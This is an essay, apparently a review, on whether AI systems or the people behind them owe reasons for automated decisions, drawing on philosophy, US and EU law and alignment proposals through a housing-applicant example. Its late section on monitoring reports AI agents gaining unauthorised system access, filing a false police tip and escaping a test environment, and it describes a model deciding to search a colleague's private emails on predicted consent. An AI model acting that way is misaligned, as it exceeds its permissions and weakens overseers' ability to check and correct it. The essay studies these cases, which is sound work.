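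Perhaps a company is conversable only because its members are. List replies that it doesn't matter how the ability arises, as long as the company as a whole has it. He grants that an AI system has no human members to provide this ability and would need some other mechanism, and he does not claim that truly conversable systems exist. This concession matters more for owing reasons than for paying fines, because when the ferry company had to defend its procedures, someone inside it could understand the question. The corporate example shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, but it does not show that a responsible agent can exist without any human members.

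List's examples of AI are mostly systems such as driverless cars and trading systems, which don't converse with the people they affect. Mira's agent can discuss at length whether a missing page is a fair reason to refuse a family in winter. This looks like conversability, but List's first condition also requires the agent to respond appropriately to its own moral judgments. The agent doesn't meet that condition if it agrees with Mira that postcodes shouldn't count and then ranks her by postcode.

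Companies are also legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and sue. List thinks AI systems might one day need a limited version of this status, and he cites a 2017 European Parliament report that recommended exploring "electronic persons" who would make good any damage they caused. One worry is that such a status would obscure human responsibility.

That could happen in Mira's office if the manager referred her complaint to the agent, the agent's insurance paid her a small sum, and no official ever had to say whether postcodes should affect who gets a flat. To prevent this, List would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible and have money or insurance behind them. He wants nobody to escape liability because "the algorithm did it". His safeguard resolves the worry only if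 the representatives have to justify decisions as well as pay for them.

### Blaming a machine without expecting an answer

Some philosophers start with what people can do to a machine rather than what the machine is. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) looks for general ways of holding very different things responsible, rather than broadening the concept of agency to include machines. He notes that people fine companies even though a company is unlikely to show the right kind of response. He accepts that this kind of responsibility falls short of what people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence.

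In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) review the useful things blame does and ask which it would still do if its target were a machine.

1. If blaming something would still do enough of the valuable things that blame does, people have some reason to blame it, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
2. Blaming AI systems would still do enough of them.
3. So people have some reason to blame AI systems.

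Altehenger and Menges abandon retribution as a reason for blaming machines, because they doubt that making the guilty suffer is good at all and find it hard to see how blame could harm a machine. They are more hopeful that blame could change a machine's behaviour. A system could learn from a database of blaming responses, or send a signal that prompts a human supervisor to reprogram it. A machine might respond to blame better than people do in one way, because a well-programmed one wouldn't blame its accuser in return.

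Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong. Altehenger and Menges say that current systems, including language models, cannot take part in that conversation because they cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions. But people also condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and learn from doing so, without expecting a reply. Similarly, pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed before other people's safety. By protesting, they stand up for themselves and show bystanders what they care about. If a robot waiter served white customers first, anyone who objected aloud would be showing solidarity with the other customers.

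This is a good defence of blaming machines, but it gives little support to the idea that machines owe reasons. Blame works best on AI systems when it is meant for bystanders and needs no response from the target, whereas a demand for reasons does need a response. Altehenger and Menges themselves distinguish whether blaming a machine makes sense from whether the machine deserves blame. Blame might still improve the agent's behaviour, but for Darwall that usefulness gives Mira no authority to demand anything of the agent.

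### Too many people to ask

Perhaps, then, the people behind the system owe the reasons. The usual difficulty is that there may be no single person who controlled or foresaw what the system did. Maximilian Kiener has proposed two ways to resolve this.

*Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (Kiener, 2022) treats responsibility as something a person can take on by saying so, much as a patient makes an operation permissible just by agreeing to it. It begins with Champagne and Tonkens's proposal that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do. Kiener thinks this cannot work for blame, because whether the commander deserves blame depends on whether she did something wrong, regardless of what she signed.

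Answerability is different, because people can properly ask someone for reasons before they know whether she is at fault. Kiener therefore proposes that people can make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. He admits that the effect may be limited. An obvious objection is that it is unclear how someone can create a responsibility just by announcing it.

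His second proposal helps with this. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends strict moral answerability, the idea that already came up in connection with managers who delegate. A person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused it or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind.

A person can owe an account of what happened without having done anything wrong. Kiener borrows the example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver took every precaution, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment of the driver's. Kiener replies that when people fail to do something they had reason to do, they still have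 reason to do something about it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. He presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

With AI systems, many people meet the two conditions. Kiener imagines Carol, who writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet roads. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres slip, and the car crashes. Neither choice would have caused the crash alone. Both people are answerable, and so are any testers and regulators who contributed. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in holding that each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. Someone who contributed little may have a less pressing duty to answer, but they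 still have one. An engineer whose faulty backup system played no part in the crash would not be answerable for it.

So Kiener thinks many people are responsible in cases where others see a responsibility gap. He thinks this creates a dilemma, because questioning all of them is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. His two proposals fit together here, because if one suitable person volunteers to answer, others can fairly question her. She already had some responsibility, so she isn't creating it from nothing.

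This position is the most useful one for someone in Mira's situation, and it also somewhat weakens the fear that a responsible machine would excuse the people behind it. If responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, an agent could owe her reasons without the manager owing her any less. But granting the agent personhood might still lead people to overlook the manager's duty, even though that duty remains.

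Kiener's account is weak in Mira's case because it applies when someone suffers a harm that others had to guard against, such as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. Mira may not have suffered such a harm if the office rightly gave the flat to a family in greater need, but she still wants to know why she was refused, partly to find out whether she has a complaint. Forst's right to justification covers her whether or not the refusal was wrong.

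The other weakness is that the answerable people can each account only for their own part. The engineer can say she tested the software, and the manager can say she checked the supplier's references. A similar account from the lorry driver could satisfy the child's parents, since they want to know whether he was careful. But Mira wants to know whether she lost the flat because of her postcode, and a dozen conscientious people could each explain what they did without any of them knowing whether she did.

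Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, starts from institutions and concludes that people owe the reasons. He shares Bovens's idea of accountability to a forum, and objects that too often nobody can question today's AI, argue with it or sanction it. He gives the historical example of the Magna Carta of 1215, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons bring a grievance to the king, and let the twenty-five enforce the charter against him. For AI, Kun proposes that the forum question a responsible party, such as the developers. He also notes that accounts of accountable AI often leave out the discussion between the forum and that party.

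### If the system kept its commitments

On Monday the agent tells Mira that the missing page is the only problem with her application. On Thursday she uploads the page. The agent starts a new conversation and refuses her application because her proof of income is six weeks old. If Daniel did this, she could hold him to what he said on Monday. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless the software around it stores a record and supplies it to the model.

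Suppose the office adds such a record. Before deciding, the agent now reads everything it has told Mira, treats her application as complete if it said so, and openly withdraws any statement that turns out to be mistaken. It would come much closer to meeting the condition of being bound by its own words, and she could rely on what it told her. Someone would have to check that it keeps to its statements when the ranking favors a different decision, and researchers can measure how stable a model's commitments are.

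For Marchettoni, a system like this would be a better candidate for the game of reasons. It would also weaken Sparrow and Flenady's footnote about machines that talk but can't act on what they say. It wouldn't weaken their main argument, because a reliable record doesn't show that a machine can answer for its actions. Almotahari's verdict wouldn't change either, since nobody could hurt the system by ignoring it.

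It would still be unclear whose commitment it was. The same model may be writing to thousands of applicants at once, and in June the supplier may replace it with a new version that reads the old records. A company remains bound by its promises when its staff change because the law attaches the promises to the company. Here the obvious party to bind is the housing office, which owns the records and controls the flats. The model could help the office keep track of its promises without making any itself, just as a diary could help Daniel remember his.

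### Whom should Mira ask?

If Sparrow and Flenady are right, Mira should ask which official vouches for the letter. If nobody does, the office has told her nothing she can hold it to, even if the page really is missing. Almotahari's argument similarly implies that when the agent says it will reconsider her case, she should get an official to say so too.

If Marchettoni or List is right, she might one day take her case to the agent first. She would argue that a missing page shouldn't outweigh two small children and a hard frost, and the agent would either defend the refusal or move her up the queue. This would be quicker than an appeal, and she would be arguing with the system that made the decision. But the agent would need to be able to change the ranking, and neither Marchettoni nor List shows that an agent in use today responds to reasons in the way this requires. Tigard, and Altehenger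 and Menges, give her grounds for complaining publicly about the agent and pressing for its correction, which may help the next applicant but doesn't get her an answer.

On Kiener's view, if the refusal wronged Mira, she can turn to the manager, the supplier's engineers and whoever wrote the priority rules. Ideally, one of them would already have agreed to answer for every refusal. That person should have the power to reopen the file, because otherwise Mira could show that the refusal was wrong and still have nowhere to sleep. She would also need records of how the agent ranked the applicants, or a way to rerun it with a different postcode.

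## Who must give reasons for automated decisions under present law?

The law places the duty to give reasons on an organisation, whether that is the agency that made the decision, the company that scored the applicant, or the office that used the AI system. It can therefore leave open whether a machine could ever owe reasons. Judges have also had to settle whether the organisation may defend a refusal with a good reason that it only thought of later, a question that matters to Mira.

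### Reasons thought of afterwards

In the United States, courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates securities markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission would not let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could, and required them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It conceded that the managers had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price, but believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

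The Supreme Court found that the courts had not forbidden this. By then the Commission had a better argument. It said long experience had shown that managers control the timing and course of a reorganisation so closely that a strict rule is wise. The Court accepted that the Commission might have decided the case on this ground. But the Commission hadn't, and the Court would judge it by what it did, "not by what it might have done". Congress had given this kind of policy judgment to the Commission, and a court that upheld the order on a new ground would be making that judgment in the Commission's place.

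Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues, complained that the Court was only making the Commission use more words. He was partly right. The Commission ruled against the managers again, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new decision. So the rule can get someone a new decision on honest grounds without changing the outcome.

American courts hold agencies to their stated reasons more strictly than they hold Congress or other courts. Stack (2007) notes that courts uphold statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment even if the trial judge gave the wrong reasons. This difference is a problem for Babic and colleagues' comparison of AI systems to trial judges, because a housing office is much more like an agency. Under a rule like the one in *Chenery*, the housing office couldn't defend the agent's refusal with a better reason found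 after Mira appealed, and someone would have to decide her case again.

The rule does not prevent the agent from recording, at the time of the decision, an acceptable reason that was not the real one. If the office refuses because of the postcode but cites the missing page in its letter that day, it has still given its grounds.

### A good reason that played no part

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts and four other justices found the decision reasonable and reasonably explained. Roberts and the remaining four justices, also a majority, found that the explanation seemed contrived.

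The evidence came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal material, which the government agreed belonged in the record. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that period mentioned voting rights. His director of policy didn't know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Commerce staff and advisers then contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

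The Supreme Court sent back Ross's decision on the citizenship question because the only reason he gave did not fit what his department had done. Courts and the public cannot scrutinise an agency's reasons if the agency may invent them. The judges never learned his real reason and did not need it to rule. They accepted that officials often have unstated motives alongside their stated ones, and they did not hold that the question was itself unlawful.

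Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and draw the courts into endless searches for documents. The majority also wanted such inquiries to be rare. Challengers ordinarily need a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a court will look into officials' thinking, and Mira has only a plausible letter, which shows neither. An AI agent may not leave behind emails about finding a rationale, either. But the office can rerun the agent with a different postcode to see whether its decision changes, a test that was impossible with Wilbur Ross.

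A reason can also be empty because it repeats a stock formula, which is easier to prove. The research group MINT (2026) describes a ruling against the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who had designated a company as a risk. The statute required him to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were unavailable, and to tell congressional committees which ones he had weighed. He sent six identical notices that discussed none, and Judge Lin concluded that he had recited the finding without making it. A housing office would be open to the same criticism if its agent told every applicant, in the same words, that it had considered her individual circumstances. Mira could raise that criticism with only a few of her neighbours' letters as evidence.

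### What a person can ask for in Europe

European Union law lets people affected by certain automated decisions ask for reasons themselves, without first suing anyone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), that it did. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

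The Court held that whoever controls the use of the data must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation satisfies this duty. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

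The words "actually applied" make this a right to a causal explanation. A company could comply fully by admitting that it had marked someone down for her postcode. She would then need another law, such as a ban on discrimination, to show that it shouldn't have done so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that a human took part in. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system in certain listed areas, including hiring, credit and essential public benefits, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, owes her this explanation. Mira's emergency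 flat would probably count as an essential public benefit.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed areas. The delay would cover the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Under the proposal, the right would keep its original date but depend on a classification that had not yet taken effect. An applicant would therefore have to check the final amendment before relying on the right.

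| Legal duty | Who bears it | Who can insist on it | What they must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *Chenery* rule | US federal agency | A court reviewing the decision | The grounds it relied on at the time |
| The rule against contrived reasons | US federal agency | A court, normally after strong evidence of bad faith | A reason that played a genuine part |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it | Organisation that controls the use of the data | The person whose data it used | The procedure and principles it actually applied |
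| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that uses the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### Explanations owed to the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that powerful organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the people they decide about. On his view, they must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to wield that power, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation. The public can only authorise power that it is able to check. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints a thousand litter constables at random and keeps no record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell him from an impostor, and Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him any authority.

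To check how an organisation uses its power, the public needs to know which rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who was responsible. One of Lazar's examples is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. An explanation of how it worked revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule the government had no right to apply.

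Lazar argues that justifications alone are not enough, since they leave open how anyone reached a decision and whether they had the authority to make it. He also distinguishes algorithms from medicines that work although nobody fully understands why. Researchers can test a drug in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. People subject to a government's or a platform's algorithm often have none of these protections.

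In Lazar's account, organisations owe the community a duty to explain, which they can meet by explaining a sensitive system to the public's representatives in private. This addresses some companies' objection that explaining an algorithm helps people to game it. He also extends the duty to private companies, and most fully to those that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. Accepting a platform's terms of use doesn't cancel the duty if the only alternative is to go offline.

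This is a persuasive case for audits and public records, but it gives Mira less than she might hope for. Lazar wants organisations to be able to explain their decisions when asked, and he thinks explaining the whole system is often enough. Unlike Forst, whose right to justification belongs to Mira personally, Lazar doubts that she would usually have a valid complaint of her own if the refusal was right, though the rest of the town might.

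### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees that the public needs to scrutinise these systems but thinks that the usual kinds of explanation can leave people more dependent on them. A counterfactual explanation, the kind that the Court of Justice said might be enough, states what would have had to be different for someone to succeed. Pamuk imagines parents getting advice from a child-protection algorithm on how to keep their child, which might be to stop drinking, enter therapy or move house. Following it gives them some power over the outcome but also gives the state power over their lives, and they must take the advice on trust because they can't see the reasons behind it. The system also selects only a few of many possible changes, and its advice implies that the problem lies with the parents.

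Pamuk argues that publishing the technical details doesn't solve this, because it mostly empowers experts from private companies who can read them. She proposes a system-level justification, which would explain in terms the public can understand why the system distributes benefits and burdens as it does, and would be judged by standards that citizens have settled politically. One of her cases is "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025 under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. Telling each student which post to delete would not have opened the policy itself to scrutiny.

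Her objection is strongest when the advice is intrusive. Telling Mira to "send us the last page" gives the office little power over her, and she would be worse off without that advice. Counterfactuals can also serve the public. Lazar would use them to find out whether a system treats similar cases alike. A justification of the whole system can't settle an individual case. The council might have excellent reasons for its order of priority, and Mira could still lose the flat because the software dropped a page.

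### When nobody can check

All these duties become harder to enforce if no one can find out what an AI system did and why. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that making systems more capable must not reduce scrutiny of them. They begin with several incidents that came to light in 2026. OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

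The challengers in the census case won because of written records in which Ross's staff discussed what they were doing. If an agent plans in a form that no one can read, its operator may truthfully say it doesn't know why the agent acted, and a duty to explain may produce little more than a guess.

Often, though, the organisation has the information and withholds it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes a dispute over nH Predict, a tool used by the American insurer UnitedHealth. Patients lost coverage for nursing and rehabilitation that their doctors thought necessary, and a Senate investigation found that the denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed. In March 2026 a federal court ordered it to hand over internal documents, including those on how it trained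 and evaluated staff, and to show how its AI review board operated. People can understand documents like these without knowing how the model works internally.

### How close the law comes to answerability

Courts hold an agency to its stated grounds, much as Brandom holds speakers to their claims, and when they send a decision back, the agency can revise it. This also fits Bovens's definition of accountability, with the court as the forum. The machine does not need to understand anything, because the organisation has staff who can.

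The law is less concerned with the exchange between the organisation and the person it has refused. Ross's department had to satisfy judges, and an office could meet its duty under Article 86 by sending Mira an accurate letter, and then ignore her reply. The GDPR goes furthest in providing for this exchange. For some fully automated decisions, it gives a person the right to have a human step in, to give her side and to contest the result.

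These rules also do not require the reason to be one that Mira could not reasonably reject. Suppose the council properly adopts a rule that any family with a missing page is refused, regardless of the weather or the children's ages. If the office applies the rule to everyone and says so honestly, it could well meet every duty in the table.

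## Can justifiability to those affected be written down as an objective?

A rule that turns away any family with a missing page might be lawful and still wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Mira can object that the rule leaves two children in the frost over one page. To defend it, the council would have to show that other people had stronger objections to every more lenient rule.

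A developer who wanted to train the housing agent to pass this test would need something that a computer could score. A common simplification is to find the strongest complaint that any individual has against each principle, and then choose the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest:

p* = argmin over p of max over i of c_i(p)

Here c_i(p) is the strength of person i's complaint against principle p. "Max over i" gives the strongest complaint anyone has against a principle, and "argmin over p" gives the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

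Suppose three families want the flat. Under rule P, the office refuses any family whose file lacks a page. Under rule Q, it holds the flat for a week while Mira looks for her missing page, and the other two families spend that week in a hostel.

| | Burden on Mira | Burden on second family | Burden on third family | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule P | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Rule Q | 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

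The office picks P if it minimises the total burden (11 against 12) and Q if it minimises the strongest complaint (5 against 9). The argument for Q is that no single person bears the total burden, so nobody can complain about it. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving painful shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for a huge audience. Scanlon thinks the station must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

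### What the formula leaves out

The numbers in the table measure how badly each rule affects people, but Scanlon recognises other grounds for objecting. A person can object that a principle treats her unfairly, or that it gave her no chance to avoid a burden. If Mira had ignored three reminders about the page, her complaint against P would be weaker, though her children would be just as cold. If P applied only to her district, her complaint would be stronger. A developer could adjust c_i(p) to reflect this, but someone would first have to do most of the moral reasoning by judging how much a reminder or an unfair distinction matters.

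The formula also ignores how many people have a complaint. A rule that burdens one family by 5 ties with a rule that burdens a thousand families by 5 each, whereas Scanlon lets numbers break such a tie. If the one family's burden rises to 5.1, the formula selects the rule that burdens the thousand. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on John Broome's theory of fairness, instead proposes respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The office might do this with a weighted lottery, in which a family with twice as strong a claim would have twice the chance of getting the flat.

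The result can reverse depending on when burdens are assessed. Suppose the council chooses its rule before anyone applies, and each of the three families is equally likely to be the one that loses a page. Each family then expects a burden of about 3.7 under P (a third of 11) and 4 under Q (a third of 12), so the formula now selects P. Contractualist philosophers, who base morality on what people could agree to, disagree about whether to count these expected burdens or only the burden on whoever actually loses out. A developer has to choose between these views, because training happens before anyone knows whose page will go missing.

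Finally, the formula can only choose from the principles on its list. If the landlord has a copy of the eviction notice, the office could telephone him, which might burden nobody by more than 1, but neither P nor Q requires the call.

### Principles from a fair process

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Geoff Keeling of Google propose getting the principles from a fair process instead of a calculation. Developers often try to align a system with people's intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling argue that both approaches give too little guidance to a system that works in many domains and deals with several parties. They also argue that both approaches have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system's actions to the people they affect, who may disagree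 deeply about what is valuable.

Mira's case shows both faults. The agent could carry out the manager's intentions perfectly, but "the manager wanted it" gives Mira no reason to accept the outcome. Telling the agent to be helpful doesn't settle whom it should help, since it can help Mira only by disappointing another family. Honesty would improve her letter but wouldn't make the decision fairer.

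Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. They say this view also reveals neglected ways a system can be misaligned. The housing agent might be an example if it satisfied both its supplier and the manager but followed a rule that no applicant had any say in.

The idea goes back to Gabriel (2020), who argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral differences, rather than try to identify the true ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applied the idea to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and allowed the principles to vary with local customs and the practice in question. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel adds that where egalitarian norms of justice apply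 to an AI system, its effects on the worst-off members of society need particular attention. This requirement brings his view closer to the complaint formula, though he doesn't propose to calculate anything.

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, but a preference alone can be misleading. In one example, a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what this means. The annotator chose the longer answer because the other one seemed snarky and dismissive in asking the user to rephrase "in English". From the choice alone, an observer might have guessed that the annotator wanted more detail.

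Bell and colleagues use a language model to turn such reasons, along with people's general statements about how AI should behave, into candidate principles. They group similar candidates, summarise each group and keep the summaries that score best. Survey participants preferred the resulting list to one that a model had inferred from preferences without reasons.

This improves on counting votes but falls short of Scanlon's test. For the general statements, the score measures how central a principle is among all the candidates, as a rough proxy for consensus. Bell and colleagues take care to keep minority values in the pool, but a grave objection that only one person raises could still drop out, even though on Scanlon's view one such objection can defeat a principle. The annotators were also comparing chatbot answers, so they had much less at stake than someone losing a flat.

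Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, are more pessimistic. They examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and training on a written constitution, and conclude that none of them gives a system enough justification or political legitimacy to take a side on questions where people reasonably disagree. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal needs a better process than these three. Voters can remove a city council whose principles they dislike, which is an advantage the council has over an AI company.

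### Bargaining with limited time

Even a good process is too slow to run for every decision. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach, and put more effort into this when the stakes are higher. The proposal grew out of a theory of human psychology. According to the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, the theory is that moral thinking approximates the result of an explicit negotiation with less effort.

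Levine and colleagues save effort in two ways. A system can imagine a negotiation or reuse an old result instead of bringing people together, and it can settle many cases at once instead of one. Combining the two gives nine methods, which might look like this in the housing office:

| | Settle this case | Settle how much each person's welfare counts | Settle a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People negotiate** | The applicants meet and agree who gets the flat | Councillors agree how much weight to give to children | Councillors pass a rule about missing pages |
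| **The system models the negotiation** | It imagines what the applicants would agree to ("virtual bargaining") | It works out how little Mira would think a refusal valued her ("implied valuation") | It imagines everyone following the rule ("universalization") |
| **The system reuses a result** | It follows the most similar past case | It applies weights that someone set earlier | It applies a stored rule |

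To choose between methods, Levine and colleagues need a measure of how good an agreement is. They suggest the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash. It takes what each person gains from an arrangement x, compared with not cooperating, and multiplies the gains together:

Δu_1(x) × Δu_2(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

The system should then pick the method m with the highest expected value of this product minus a penalty, C(m, x_m). Here x_m is the arrangement the method leads to, and the penalty includes computing and the trouble of getting information from people. Suppose looking up a rule gives a product of 6, and imagining a negotiation would add 2 to the penalty. The system should imagine the negotiation if doing so would raise the product to 9, but use the rule if it would raise the product only to 7.

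To test this, Levine and colleagues gave four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) a set of moral dilemmas with yes-or-no answers. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his absent neighbour's property. The easy cases include pouring concrete down the drains for ten cents, and the hard ones include replacing one flower with a plastic one for a million dollars. The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In one hard case, an agent has to decide whether to open a file in a colleague's restricted folder, which a permissions error has exposed, to win a million-dollar grant.

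Each model answered under four prompts. The first asked only for a judgment, the second told the model to find and apply the obvious rules, and the third told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to use a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and otherwise to simulate a negotiation. Simulated negotiation got nearly every answer right but took the most effort, measured by the amount of text produced. Applying rules took little effort and worked well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. The fourth prompt fell in between, with models using rules for most easy cases and negotiation more often for hard ones. It seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

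The trade-off between effort and accuracy is believable, but "accuracy" here means agreement with labels that Levine and colleagues set themselves. They labelled an answer correct if it produced mutual benefit, and in the negotiation prompt they told the model to maximise mutual benefit and ignore any other moral ideas it had learned. The right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. A model could therefore have scored perfectly just by detecting which stories offered large rewards for small harms.

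The stories also show how much we can assume when we imagine an agreement. Hank may spend the million dollars however he likes. If his neighbour were present, he could demand a share before giving up his flower, but because he is absent, he gets nothing unless Hank is generous. In another story, an agent can save a project by searching the private email archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and can't be reached. DeepSeek R1 refused to search it when it gave a direct judgment or followed rules. When it simulated a negotiation, it decided that Chloe would consent because the project protected her job, and this matched the answer key. But the archive might also have held something she wanted to keep private. If she complains when she gets back, the agent can tell her only that it predicted her consent, which is a weak justification because she never gave it.

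Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that mutual benefit differs from Scanlon's standard, and say that much of their framework would work with either. The difference is large in Mira's case. Only one family can have the flat and the rest gain nothing, so the Nash product is zero whoever gets it. A lottery would give every family some expected gain, but the product is highest when all the families have equal chances, however much more one of them needs the flat. If one family's gain from the flat were ten times larger, the product would be ten times larger for every possible lottery, so the ranking of the lotteries would stay the same. Under Scanlon's standard, Mira could certainly object that this ignores how much each family needs the flat.

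Bargaining also favours people who can walk away without losing much. A family with nowhere to sleep would agree to almost anything. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest modifying the framework to centre on impartial deliberation. They think this version could both identify principles for alignment and guide a system's moral reasoning efficiently. Both also co-wrote Levine's paper, so they are sympathetic to the framework they want to modify. If impartial deliberators ignore who can hold out longest, the change would remove the worst feature of bargaining for Mira. However, a system would still be imagining the deliberation.

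### Asking people and imagining them

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a discussion, and that this discussion must actually take place rather than be imagined. People can be wrong about what others need, and those others can correct them only if they are present. People may also come to see their own needs differently when they have to explain them. Forst also requires actual discussion.

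Habermas says the "forceless force of the better argument" should settle such a discussion. In *Habermas, democratic discourse, and class*, Herzog (2026) remembers sensing a tension around this idea as a young student and an outsider to academic philosophy. Mira might sense one too if she had to argue with the council's lawyers.

A model that imagines Mira's objections might well think of the frost and the children. But it can't know that her landlord has a copy of the notice unless somebody tells it, and it can't refuse on her behalf. *AI enters public discourse* recalls Habermas's distinction between observing the world and taking part in an interaction. A model predicting what Mira would say is an observer, even if its prediction is right.

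Including the model in the discussion might not help, either. According to *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots do not count as proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense. They adapt to what users type, but they don't reflect on their own conduct and change it in the way his theory requires.

A model can still assist people who are talking to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a "Habermas Machine" that reads participants' opinions, drafts a statement for the group and revises it after they criticise it. The researchers trained it to maximise the group's approval. This answers much of Habermas's worry because the objections come from real people, but somebody may still have good reason to reject a statement with high average approval.

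In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can stand in for people. The models played 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions that real national surveys had also covered. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, the answers of each demographic group differed from those of the real group by 29 percentage points on average. On housing support for young families, 98% of the characters favoured looser income limits for loans, compared with 53% of real respondents. In 110 comparisons where one real group supported a position more than another did, the characters reproduced the direction of the difference only 49 times. None of the six models did so more than 51 times.

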